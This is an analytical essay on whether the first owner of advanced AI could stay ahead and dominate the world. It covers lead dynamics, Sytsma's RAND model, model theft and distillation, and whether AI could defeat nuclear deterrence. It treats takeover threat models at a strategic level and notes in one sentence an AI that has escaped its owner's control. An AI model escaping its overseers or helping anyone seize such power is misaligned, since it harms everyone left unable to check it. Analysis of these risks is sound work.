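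The Spanish conquerors used inventions from across a connected landmass. Gunpowder came from China, and people first tamed horses on the Eurasian steppe. The people the Spanish conquered had been developing separately, and their defeat fits Hanson's view that smaller, isolated economies fall behind. The conquerors were also not the first owners of their weapons, since every army in Europe had similar ones.

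Albuquerque's conquests are harder for the critics to explain, because the ports he attacked traded widely and some of them had cannon. But he captured harbours without conquering any empires. He failed to take Aden in 1513, and merchants went on sending spices through the Red Sea to Egypt. His success looks more like naval superiority than practically unlimited power.

Time to adapt made much of the difference. The Aztec capital fell little more than two years after Cortés landed. Inca commanders learned how to fight cavalry and later won battles against the Spanish, but by then Pizarro had allies and a base, and more Spaniards kept arriving. Japan had decades to adapt. After American warships forced their way into Tokyo Bay in 1853, Japan bought foreign ships, hired foreign engineers and sent students abroad, and in 1905 it defeated Russia. Japan also kept its own government throughout,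 and Western companies willingly sold it what it needed.

### Frontier AI and the world economy

In 2026 the most advanced AI systems depend on worldwide division of labour about as heavily as any product does. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips in the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can make, with mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and Japanese companies supply many of the specialised chemicals. American AI developers employ researchers from China, India and Europe, and have taken money from investors in Japan and the Gulf states.

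So frontier AI doesn't meet Hanson's first requirement, because a small group of researchers can't keep advancing at will if it needs new chips from four or five countries.

But a developer could lose some of its suppliers and hardly notice for a while, because installed chips run for years. If a tenth of its working chips failed each year, a company that could buy no more would still have 73 percent of them after three years, and it would keep the data and models it already had. Data centres need a constant supply of electricity, but it usually comes from nearby. The supply chain therefore limits how fast a leader can expand over several years, but it would do little to stop an intelligence explosion that took a few months and ran on existing machines.

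Automation is also reducing the need for people inside the leading companies. Rendall and colleagues noted that coding agents now do a crucial part of the engineering there. This weakens the central premise of Sandberg's argument, that a group has to be large because no person can master many specialisms. A single language model already has a working knowledge of chemistry, law and programming, and its owner can run thousands of copies. The smallest group that could keep advancing might then be a few people with a great many computers.

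The models have much less information about skills that nobody has written down. When TSMC built a factory in Arizona, it brought hundreds of experienced workers from Taiwan to help install and start the equipment. An AI company that wanted to make its own chips would need the machines and either workers with that kind of experience or robots able to acquire it.

In his replies to the 1998 comments, Vinge suggested a useful sign. If a singularity were developing, the most effective research organisations would not suffer crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few AI researchers more than $100 million each, so good researchers were still very scarce. But a company can compete for a few exceptional people while automating the work of many others.

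The suppliers that the leader depends on also sell to its rivals. Nvidia sells chips to several leading AI companies, and TSMC makes chips for most of the companies that design their own. When either supplier improves its products, all its customers benefit.

The need for money has a similar effect. AI companies pay for their computers partly by selling access to their models, which lets rivals see what is possible and learn from the models' answers. UberTool's plan to keep everything secret until the end would be very hard to finance at this scale. A developer could partly avoid this problem by selling its older models and using the newest only for its own research. It would keep its income, and its rivals would have to guess how far ahead it was.

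## Can the first owner stay far enough ahead?

Because a lead is worth more when capability grows faster, a few months could be trivial or enormous. If capability doubles every *d* months and the follower is *L* months behind on the same path, the leader is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable. As an illustration, a four-month lead gives:

| Doubling time | Leader's capability compared with the follower's |
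|---|---|
| One year | 1.3 times |
| Four months | 2 times |
| One month | 16 times |

In all three cases, the follower reaches every point on the path four months after the leader. A leader that is 16 times as capable therefore has four months to use today's system before its rival has one equally good. If progress levels off, perhaps because chips run short, the follower catches up four months later.

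Real competitors also copy each other, and a lead can help its holder pull further ahead. To combine these effects, we can measure the gap in doublings, so that a leader twice as capable is one doubling ahead. If being ahead widens this gap by 30 percent a year and copying narrows it by 20 percent, the gap grows by about 10 percent a year and doubles in about seven years. A leader who started twice as capable is then four times as capable. If the two rates are swapped, the gap halves in about seven years, and the same leader is then only 1.4 times as capable.

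Whether the lead grows or shrinks depends on which rate is higher, not on its initial size. But a large lead that is shrinking may still last long enough for its owner to use it.

### Leads in past technology races

Bostrom compared the likely length of an AI takeoff with the leads in earlier races for strategic technologies. His table covered nuclear weapons, missiles and spaceflight. According to Katja Grace's summary, the leaders were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next competitor. Counting from one country's first success to the next country's, the lags in these races were roughly as follows:

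| Technology | First country | Second country | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Full-scale hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Intercontinental missile, full-range test | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
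| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads, in service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | 5 years |

If a takeoff lasted only days, a project with any of these leads would finish before its rival had started. If it lasted decades, several projects would probably catch up before it ended. If it lasted months or years, either outcome would be possible, because the takeoff would be about as long as the leads.

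Even a rival that starts its own takeoff before the leader has finished may end up far behind. Suppose that a project's first doubling takes six months, and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. After almost twelve months, the leader has doubled ten times and is 1,024 times as capable as when it started. A follower one month behind is only about 12 times as capable as it was at the start. (Growth like this can't continue, since the project would become infinitely capable at twelve months.)

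One participant in the discussion that Grace led asked why a rival who could read the leader's code wouldn't simply run it. Others answered that the rival might be slow to accept that its own approach had lost, and that the code might suit different computers from the rival's. These are decent reasons to expect a delay of weeks, but weaker reasons to expect one of many months, especially if the rival can see that the leader's system works.

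The comparison with bombs and rockets is imperfect for the same reason. Even with stolen bomb designs, the Soviet Union had to make its own plutonium. A country that stole a finished AI model would have the product itself, though it would need enough chips to run it.

### Leaks at human speed

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (AI Impacts, 2019) that one project could get far enough ahead even without a sudden jump in capability. A "soft" takeoff is gradual, with many projects improving together over years. He assumed for the sake of argument that the arrival of advanced AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast.

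Kokotajlo thought that at several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. His example was Germany in 1939, with its tanks and aircraft, fighting the world of 1910. The same advantage would require a lead of three years if technology advanced 10 times as fast, or about four months if it advanced 100 times as fast.

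No country got thirty years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, because machines and skilled workers crossed borders much sooner than that. Britain tried to keep its inventions at home and failed. Kokotajlo thought an AI project might succeed where Britain failed, because leaks depend on people. A spy may need years to get a trusted job, and engineers change employers only every few years. If research went 50 times as fast and spying only twice as fast, the leader would make 25 times as much progress between leaks as before.

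In an exchange on AI Impacts, somebody told Kokotajlo that the leader would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. He answered that the leader can use everything other people publish and add its own secrets, so it only has to produce more secrets than any single rival. He put the chance that some project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in this kind of future at 30 percent or more.

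Readers first objected that Germany in 1939 relied on fuel and materials that the world of 1910 could not have supplied, so its tanks might have stopped. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have seized Western Europe's industry before its supplies ran out, but he accepted that he might be wrong. The United States also had roughly a thirty-year lead in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan in 2001, but the Taliban retook the country twenty years later.

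The thirty-year figure also applies to great powers, which already own a large part of the world. A project that spends $1 billion a year accounts for about one part in 100,000 of the world economy. It would need about 17 doublings to match the rest of the world economy, and most of what needs explaining is how it would achieve them. Kokotajlo thought spending was a poor measure of how close someone was to taking over, and he again pointed to Cortés.

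Money is a more serious difficulty. Kokotajlo thought a leader could live on investors' money for years, as the AI company DeepMind had done. But if AI made the economy grow very fast, companies that sold their technology and reinvested the proceeds would soon be much richer than one that kept everything to itself. If they all started with equal budgets, and the sellers' budgets doubled every year while the secretive project's stayed the same, each seller would have eight times as much to spend as the secretive project after three years. Kokotajlo accepted much of this point, but suggested that a government could tax the growing economy and give the money to one secret project.

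A company could also earn money by selling access to its system without revealing how it works, as search engines do, though rivals could still learn from the system's answers.

Kokotajlo's central claim about leaks depends on who is copying. Copying will be as slow as he expects if the follower has only human engineers. But if the follower has AI almost as good as the leader's, that AI can also study stolen designs and take products apart, so copying should speed up along with invention. Slow copying therefore does more to preserve a large lead than to create one.

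A trained AI model could be stolen quickly because it is stored in one or more files. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy a terabyte in a little over two hours. The thief would then have the leader's current system, but the leader would start to pull ahead again with its next improvement.

Kokotajlo later found what he called a big mistake in his original argument, and he never finished the improved version he had promised. One reviewer thought that the central claim survived the correction but that the conclusion had changed considerably.

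### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country might also pull ahead without attacking anyone, by growing faster than everyone else. Under ordinary exponential growth, a larger economy doesn't increase its relative lead. If two economies both grow by 3 percent a year and one is 25 percent larger, it stays 25 percent larger.

The result changes if growth speeds up. At 3 percent a year, an economy that is 25 percent larger is about seven and a half years ahead. If the smaller economy follows the same path seven and a half years later, and output eventually doubles every year, the larger economy will be seven and a half doublings ahead, which makes it more than 180 times as large.

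Growth might speed up in this way because advanced AI and robots could let a country manufacture more workers. Today a richer country can build more factories, but it can't make more people to work in them. If AI and robots did that work, the country could use the extra output to build still more of them. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth nearly this much.

Trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade grow partly together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or group of allies would therefore need to produce more than half of the world's output before it could safely cut off the others and outgrow them.

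AI might put its first owner far enough ahead. Britain's share of world output rose roughly eightfold between 1500 and 1900. The United States now produces one dollar of output for every three produced elsewhere. If American output rose by the same factor relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce eight dollars for every three produced elsewhere, or about 73 percent of world output. The United States, Europe and Japan together already produce close to half.

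The best objection is that technology would spread. Even if American companies had the best AI, most of the world's factories and workers would be in other countries. The companies would earn the most by renting their AI to those factories. The factories would then build the new machines abroad, where local engineers could study them and local governments could tax them. A country trying to outgrow the rest of the world would have to stop its own companies from making their most profitable sales.

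Such a policy seems unlikely in a democracy with several competing AI companies. It is easier to imagine if a small group has seized power, or if one bloc of countries wants to leave a hostile bloc behind. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are already a mild example of the second case.

A single company would find it harder still. Suppose it owned $1 trillion worth of factories and robots, while the rest of the world had $400 trillion worth of physical capital. Its capital would have to double almost nine times to overtake everyone else's. If the company expected a rival to match its AI in nine months, that would mean doubling about once a month. No industry like today's can grow that fast, although Drexler's factories could.

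The company would also need help from suppliers with near-monopolies, such as ASML. A supplier could demand a large share of the profits or wait a few months for the second-best AI company to make an offer. The company might try to buy the supplier, hire away its staff or design its own machines. All of these take time, and its lead may not last long enough.

Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that claimed the rest would have far more energy than all the others combined. But a country with 60 percent of world output might be able to claim only about 60 percent of the new resources, unless whoever got there first could keep everyone else out.

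Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find similar assumptions in the political case for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Supporters of a race assume that the winner will control AGI while its competitors do not, and that this will let it dominate them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would give anyone complete domination, and note that without it the losers may catch up in time.

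### The RAND model

Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends partly on the strength of several feedback loops. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, models these loops in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026). He defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which economic feedback makes an initial lead grow, so that the follower becomes less and less able to catch up.

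The model has two competing blocs, a leader and a follower. Sytsma tracks the gaps between them in four things:

| Gap | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of AI technology | AI that improves AI, and lessons from using it | Imitation and obsolescence |
| Deployment, or how widely the economy uses AI | Better technology | Adoption by the follower, and the leader's shortage of hardware |
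| Hardware, such as chips and data centres | Income that the leader reinvests | The follower's own construction |
| Other capital | Higher income | Wear and replacement |

Together, the gaps in technology, deployment and capital determine the gap in income. The equation for technology is the most important:

*Change in technology gap = initial advantage + λ × technology gap + β × deployment gap*

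The number λ (lambda) combines imitation with self-improvement. If it is negative, the technology gap tends to close by itself. If it is positive, the gap grows faster as it widens, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. The number β (beta) measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely.

The lead can also grow when λ is negative. Sytsma describes a "development flywheel" in which wide use of AI produces data that improve the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. The lead grows if the product of these two effects' strengths is greater than the product of the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would otherwise close. In one of his examples, each effect has a strength of 0.9 and each gap would otherwise close at a rate of 0.2. Since 0.81 is greater than 0.04, the lead grows even though imitation is fast.

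A loop through hardware can do the same. The leader earns more, buys more chips, uses AI more widely, learns from it and earns more again. In this loop, a chip shortage can protect the leader rather than help the follower, because the leader has more money to spend on expanding the supply.

#### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. He ran 4,000 simulations of twenty years each. The leader began with an advantage lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

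| Initial advantage | Capital adjusts | Lead closes | Lead grows, but stays below 100 times | Lead reaches 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

A hundredfold income gap is extreme. To reach it from equality in twenty years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, that would be ten times the follower's entire income every year. In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after twenty years.

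A longer initial advantage widened the final gap but hardly changed how often the gap closed. This fits the simple two-rate example, where the feedback, not the size of the lead, determines whether the gap grows or shrinks.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The hardware loop accounted for another 80 and the flywheel for two. In a shorter article with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median time to reach the gap of about 10 years through an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years through the slower loops. The fastest explosions took about three years.

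#### How much the results depend on the ranges

These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ, so they aren't real-world probabilities. He drew λ evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so it was positive in about five eighths of the runs. In his equations, a positive λ always makes the lead grow, so most of the runs were bound to diverge.

His totals allow a rough check. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λ, and 78 percent of them reached the hundredfold gap. Only about 5 percent of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λ did. Someone who gave λ a 10 percent chance of being positive, and accepted the rest of the model, would put the overall chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent.

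The top of the range for λ is also partly a guess. Sytsma started from an estimate that progress in AI software has recently been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, or a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He assumed that automated research would make this progress four times as fast, which adds three times 1.4 to the leader's growth rate. He also assumed that half of software progress would matter for the overall quality of the technology, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would remain after rivals imitated the leader. Multiplying these together gives a λ of about 0.5. If only a tenth of the extra speed remained, λ would be about 0.2, and the technology gap would take more than three years to double instead of less than a year and a half.

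So the model doesn't settle how fast AI technology will spread, which is the main thing people disagree about. It shows that a lead can keep growing without an intelligence explosion, though in these simulations it rarely became enormous that way. Sytsma says that the results are not forecasts and that a decisive economic advantage is not inevitable.

#### What the follower could do

Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of data centres. In its strong form, this prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented the gap in 19 percent and 1 percent of those runs, respectively.

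Acting earlier usually helped the follower more than acting more forcefully. But the follower might not be able to act at all. To deny chips to a leading bloc five times as rich, it would have to control something the bloc couldn't make or buy elsewhere. The Netherlands and Taiwan have that kind of control today, but most countries don't.

The model leaves out several things that could slow a leader. It has no third countries or alliances, and the strength of each feedback loop stays constant for twenty years, so progress never hits a ceiling. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and that its owners can control it. The first assumption probably makes the leader's income grow too easily, at least in the early years, when people would still do some of the work.

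The model also measures income rather than power. Sytsma says a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader could force others to obey. A country can be far poorer than its neighbour and still be very hard to conquer.

### How far apart AI developers are

So far, competitors have followed the leading AI developers quickly. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests. According to *Decisive Economic Advantage*, DeepSeek appeared to do this by being more efficient, despite American export controls and with far less computing power.

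The research group Epoch AI has tried to measure such lags by comparing the best closed models with the best open ones, which anyone can download. In 2024 it estimated that open models were about a year behind. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. The UK's AI Security Institute gave a range of four to eight months that December. The figures differ partly because they rely on different tests, and a single new release can change them.

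The lead among closed models has also changed often. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each had the highest-scoring model on major tests at some point since the start of 2024. A company that was using its lead to get further ahead should have been able to stay in first place, but none of them did for long.

This is good evidence that AI technology has spread quickly so far, but weaker evidence about the future, because AI was doing much less of the research when most of these lags were measured. If research speeds up, the same three-month lag would mean a larger difference in capability.

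The developers also differ much more in computing power than in test scores. Sytsma points out that DeepSeek's efficiency narrowed the gap in capability but didn't close the gaps in deployment or infrastructure. A company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model. If those copies do useful research, the company may pull ahead later even though the two models score the same today.

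#### Copying and theft

Some of this catching up comes from copying. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained its model by distillation from OpenAI's. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accused, and neither accusation shows how much the copying helped.

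Distillation also works only while the leader lets customers use its model. A follower that has relied on distillation may look closer to the leader than it is, and could fall behind quickly if the leader stopped selling access.

People have taken models and designs more directly too. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers that make up a trained system. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. He had copied the files over about a year while working there.

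These cases suggest that a leader may not find it easy to keep its secrets. But Meta had given its model to many outsiders, and a project that expected to dominate the world would guard its best system much more carefully. It might let only a few people access the weights and limit how much data could leave the building. As AI took over the research, fewer employees would know enough to be worth recruiting as spies.

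#### Models nobody outside has seen

These measurements compare only models that outsiders can test, but developers finish their models before they release them. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 by August 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023. For those seven months, anyone who judged the company by its public models would have underestimated what it could build.

Suppose the best public models of two companies are three months apart. If the leader releases its models nine months after finishing them and the follower releases its own after three, the real gap is nine months. If the follower waits longer than the leader, it may be ahead.

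Withholding a model doesn't always preserve a lead. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version because people might misuse it. That August, two recent graduates released their own model of the same size, which they had built from the published description. OpenAI released the original in November. However, OpenAI had explained how GPT-2 worked, while a company that wanted to keep its lead would publish nothing.

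## Could others resist the owner?

A first owner that kept its lead would still face nine states with nuclear weapons, which would be just as destructive right after someone built a superintelligence. Sandberg's first condition for a dominant technology is that no other technology can stop it, so the owner would have to prevent nuclear retaliation or survive it. His fourth condition is that the owner must be willing to act even if desperate groups might retaliate irrationally.

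### Wonder weapons

Some analysts think AI might produce a weapon that removes this obstacle. Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that "wonder weapons" were the first of five problems AGI would create. He based his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, on a paper he had written with his RAND colleague Joel Predd. According to The Washington Times (2025), he said such a weapon might emerge suddenly and give its owner a significant first-mover advantage.

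Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* imagines a weapon that could get past cyber defences, disable enemy command systems and outwit any opponent. The description leaves out how the weapon would work, so it is hard to judge whether anyone could build it. Aschenbrenner was more specific. According to the Institute for Law & AI, he expects superintelligent AI to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. A country that could do this might demand tribute from all the others, but the institute is unsure that AI would make it possible.

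The political scientist James Fearon thinks such arguments are too easy to make. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he compares the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything that physics allows, nobody can rule out any threat or plan a defence against it.

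Fearon argues that even a superintelligence could not predict a coin toss in a closed room, so a general who chose a route of attack by tossing a coin could keep it secret until the orders went out. A superintelligence would also lack information about most of what determines how a war unfolds. And because no country has ever tried to destroy another's nuclear arsenal, it would have no real cases to learn from.

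### Could an AI power prevent retaliation?

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, asked the same question in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" They explained their reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to launch, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

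Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy because they are hard to find. AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. But radar barely penetrates seawater, the oceans are noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another. A defender could also confuse the search by playing recordings of submarines underwater. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if submarines in the oceans became easy to find, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in large lakes.

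The US Navy did track Soviet submarines well for parts of the Cold War. They were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Even then, Winter-Levy said, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. AI is much better suited to finding these, because the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Winter-Levy thought AI could greatly shrink the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. But the defender could hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive the trucks faster, all without advanced AI.

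Missile defence is difficult because warheads travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and can arrive within half an hour, and because decoys usually cost less than the interceptors fired at them. Winter-Levy cited a cost of about $3.5 trillion over twenty years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even perfect missile defence would not stop weapons that arrive by other routes. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean underwater.

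Attacks on command systems are the hardest to assess, because outsiders know little about the networks and AI is quickly getting better at hacking. But an attacker can't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and a successful attack might only delay retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to set off retaliation if its leaders were dead.

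These replies are convincing if rivals have time to respond, but Lalwani said a fast takeoff could change that. A rival might not notice that AI had become much better at reading satellite images the attacker already had, and would then have no reason to add decoys. It would be much more likely to notice thousands of new interceptors or underwater sensors.

### How many warheads would get through?

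Suppose a rival has 600 warheads, about as many as China has according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*. The attacker tries to stop each one, either by destroying it before launch or by shooting it down. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all of them is *p*^600.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
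|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 94% |

A system that works 99 percent of the time would be excellent by the standards of most weapons, yet it would almost certainly let a nuclear explosion through. At 99.9 percent, the attacker would still suffer at least one explosion 45 percent of the time. (The example assumes that the rival could launch all 600. If it kept many of them in storage, the attacker would have an easier task.)

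The attempts would not be independent. The warheads on one submarine survive or sink together, and a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the others. Suppose the attacker's system stops 99.9 percent of warheads when it works properly, but has a 5 percent chance of a hidden flaw that lets half of them through. The chance that none gets through falls only slightly, from 55 to 52 percent, but the average number that get through rises from 0.6 to about 16, because the rare failures let so many through.

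Correlation can also make complete success more likely. Suppose the whole system in the first row of the table either works perfectly or fails completely. The average is still six warheads, but there is now a 99 percent chance that none arrives and a 1 percent chance that all 600 do, a gamble that a reckless leader might take.

The attacker also wouldn't know which row of the table described its situation. Engineers would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a system works at least 99.9 percent of the time, and about 30,000 for 99.99 percent. AI could run far more simulations, but if they misrepresented the rival's decoys, they would all be wrong in the same way. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the chance of success for an attack with thousands of uncertain steps and no rehearsal.

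### What if defence became cheap?

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming a nuclear power has always been possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building interceptors will run out of money first. But if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a rival without such AI still paid $1 million per missile, the country with the AI could build ten interceptors for the price of one missile.

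The AI power could spend the savings on several huge projects at once. Pimpale suggests satellites that search the oceans for submarines, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A poorer rival could build more missiles and hide them better, but each addition might cost the rival more than it would cost the AI power to counter.

This is a serious reply to Fearon, because many of his countermeasures assume that hiding stays cheaper than finding. But the interceptor in the example becomes a hundred times cheaper, while Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware only about tenfold by the mid-2030s. After a tenfold cut, the interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys.

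Even a tenfold cut in costs would be hard to achieve. According to accounts given by Pimpale, two rocket companies spend about 50 to 70 percent of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only to a half or a third of their current level. For a tenfold cut, manufacturing and materials would also have to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale expects some of this to happen, because much of the price of a specialised component covers design and testing. Highly automated factories could cut costs much further, but they would take time to build.

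### How much damage would the owner accept?

An attacker willing to lose some cities might not need to stop every warhead. Nuclear strategists have long argued about this, according to Winter-Levy. Many academics think destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the rest could still devastate the United States. American policymakers have long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty, and have therefore supported attacks on enemy weapons to limit the damage.

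How much damage is too much is a matter of judgment. In the 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought that deterring the Soviet Union required being able to kill at least a fifth of its people. British planners settled for being able to destroy Moscow. An owner who expected to rule the world for centuries might accept losses that no elected leader would consider over a border dispute.

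More precise weapons might also make the owner more willing to attack. Pimpale thinks accurate missiles with small warheads could reduce deaths in the target country from tens of millions to tens of thousands. That would weaken the moral objection to a first strike, but it would not protect the attacker's cities from the warheads the strike missed.

A destroyed country would gain nothing from revenge, so retaliating would be irrational in Sandberg's sense. Nuclear deterrence still depends on making retaliation likely, which systems such as Perimeter are designed to do.

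Deterrence works only by threatening something the other side values. Pimpale points out in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that it fails against leaders who don't care whether their people live. An AI that had escaped its owner's control might also care much less about cities, but a nuclear war could still hurt it badly until it had safe supplies of its own.

The owner could also try to make rivals give way through threats alone. It would have to convince them that it could find their weapons, and they would immediately start moving and hiding those weapons. A secret advantage is therefore more useful for a surprise attack than for a threat. An advantage in cheap production would suit threats better, because revealing it would not make it much easier to defeat.

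### Hiding and infiltration

Sandberg listed hiding and infiltration, which need no arsenal, among the things that might stop a dominant technology. Vinge's novel *The Peace War* (1984) shows how they might work. The managers of a laboratory use a force field to seal armies and governments inside indestructible spheres, then rule the world and ban most advanced technology. Small groups of inventors, including the man who discovered the force field, keep working in secret. They eventually build a smaller force field generator that needs much less power, and use it to defeat the rulers.

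Real fugitives have also survived against much stronger enemies. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States took almost ten years to find Osama bin Laden, who was living near Pakistan's main military academy. But he spent those years avoiding telephones and the internet and could do little besides send messages by courier. People who hide this thoroughly can keep the owner's power from being complete, but they will struggle to run an army or a chip factory.

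AI would also make hiding harder. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a population of 16 million and still missed a great deal. An owner with enough computers could have AI listen to every phone call and watch every street camera. The Vietnamese communists, whom Winter-Levy cites as having defeated a technologically superior enemy, did not face surveillance on this scale.

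Infiltration could be more dangerous to the owner because it uses the owner's territory and staff. A rival might recruit an engineer or sabotage a data centre from inside. Fearon also suggests that if missile defence became too good, nuclear states could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Ukraine used a similar method with ordinary weapons in June 2025, when it launched drones from trucks deep inside Russia to attack bombers at several airfields.

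Fearon answers the idea that AI would detect every attempt to smuggle in a bomb with a joke rather than an argument: "That would really be something." Border surveillance could become much better than it is today, but the owner would have to find every bomb, because a smuggler would need to get only one through.

### Could wealth subdue rivals without war?

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons have made wealth less useful for coercion, so even an owner with an enormous economy might struggle to get its way without fighting. He compares war before 1945 to wrestling, in which the stronger side usually won, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war. A weak country can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome.

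Winter-Levy's main example is North Korea. It has about 2 percent of China's population and 7 percent of America's, yet neither country can safely invade it. According to Winter-Levy, the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times as large as North Korea's, yet the two countries have failed to make it give up its nuclear weapons. So even the hundredfold income gap in Sytsma's model would not necessarily let the leader dictate terms to a nuclear-armed follower.

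But nuclear weapons mainly protect the things a country would risk destruction for, such as its territory and its government's survival. A rich owner could still win many smaller disputes over trade, technical standards or access to space, and the gains might add up over several decades.

The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons in 1991, but they did not prevent it from breaking up after years of economic trouble. Ukraine then gave up the warheads on its territory, which it had never fully controlled, in return for security assurances, money and nuclear fuel. An owner that could offer cheap medicine, energy and AI might persuade other governments to make similar bargains. But Russia kept its weapons and its independence, so winning the economic contest did not give the United States control over its main rival.

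The more than 180 countries without nuclear weapons would have much less protection. Some have nuclear-armed allies, but an ally might not risk its own cities for them. So even if Fearon's argument is correct, the first owner could gain great power over most of the world. This would fall short of dominance, because a few governments could still refuse to obey.

Subversion might also get around nuclear weapons. Fearon admits that his argument would fail if one side's AI could control the minds of the other side's leaders, though he doesn't expect this. He does expect AI to make propaganda more effective, and worries mainly about small groups using it to destroy trust in governments. A first owner could use the same methods on a larger scale, and it is hard to threaten nuclear war over a campaign nobody can trace. Winter-Levy notes, however, that cyberattacks and information campaigns have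 so far rarely forced nuclear powers to do anything important.

### What would the owner do with a lead?

Governments talk openly about winning at AI but say much less about what they would do next. Pimpale notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan describes a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's remark "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cite a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence.

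"Dominance" in an industry can simply mean selling the best products, and none of these statements amounts to a plan for ruling the world. But a rival government can't safely assume that the aim is only commercial, especially if the government making them is also building missile defences.

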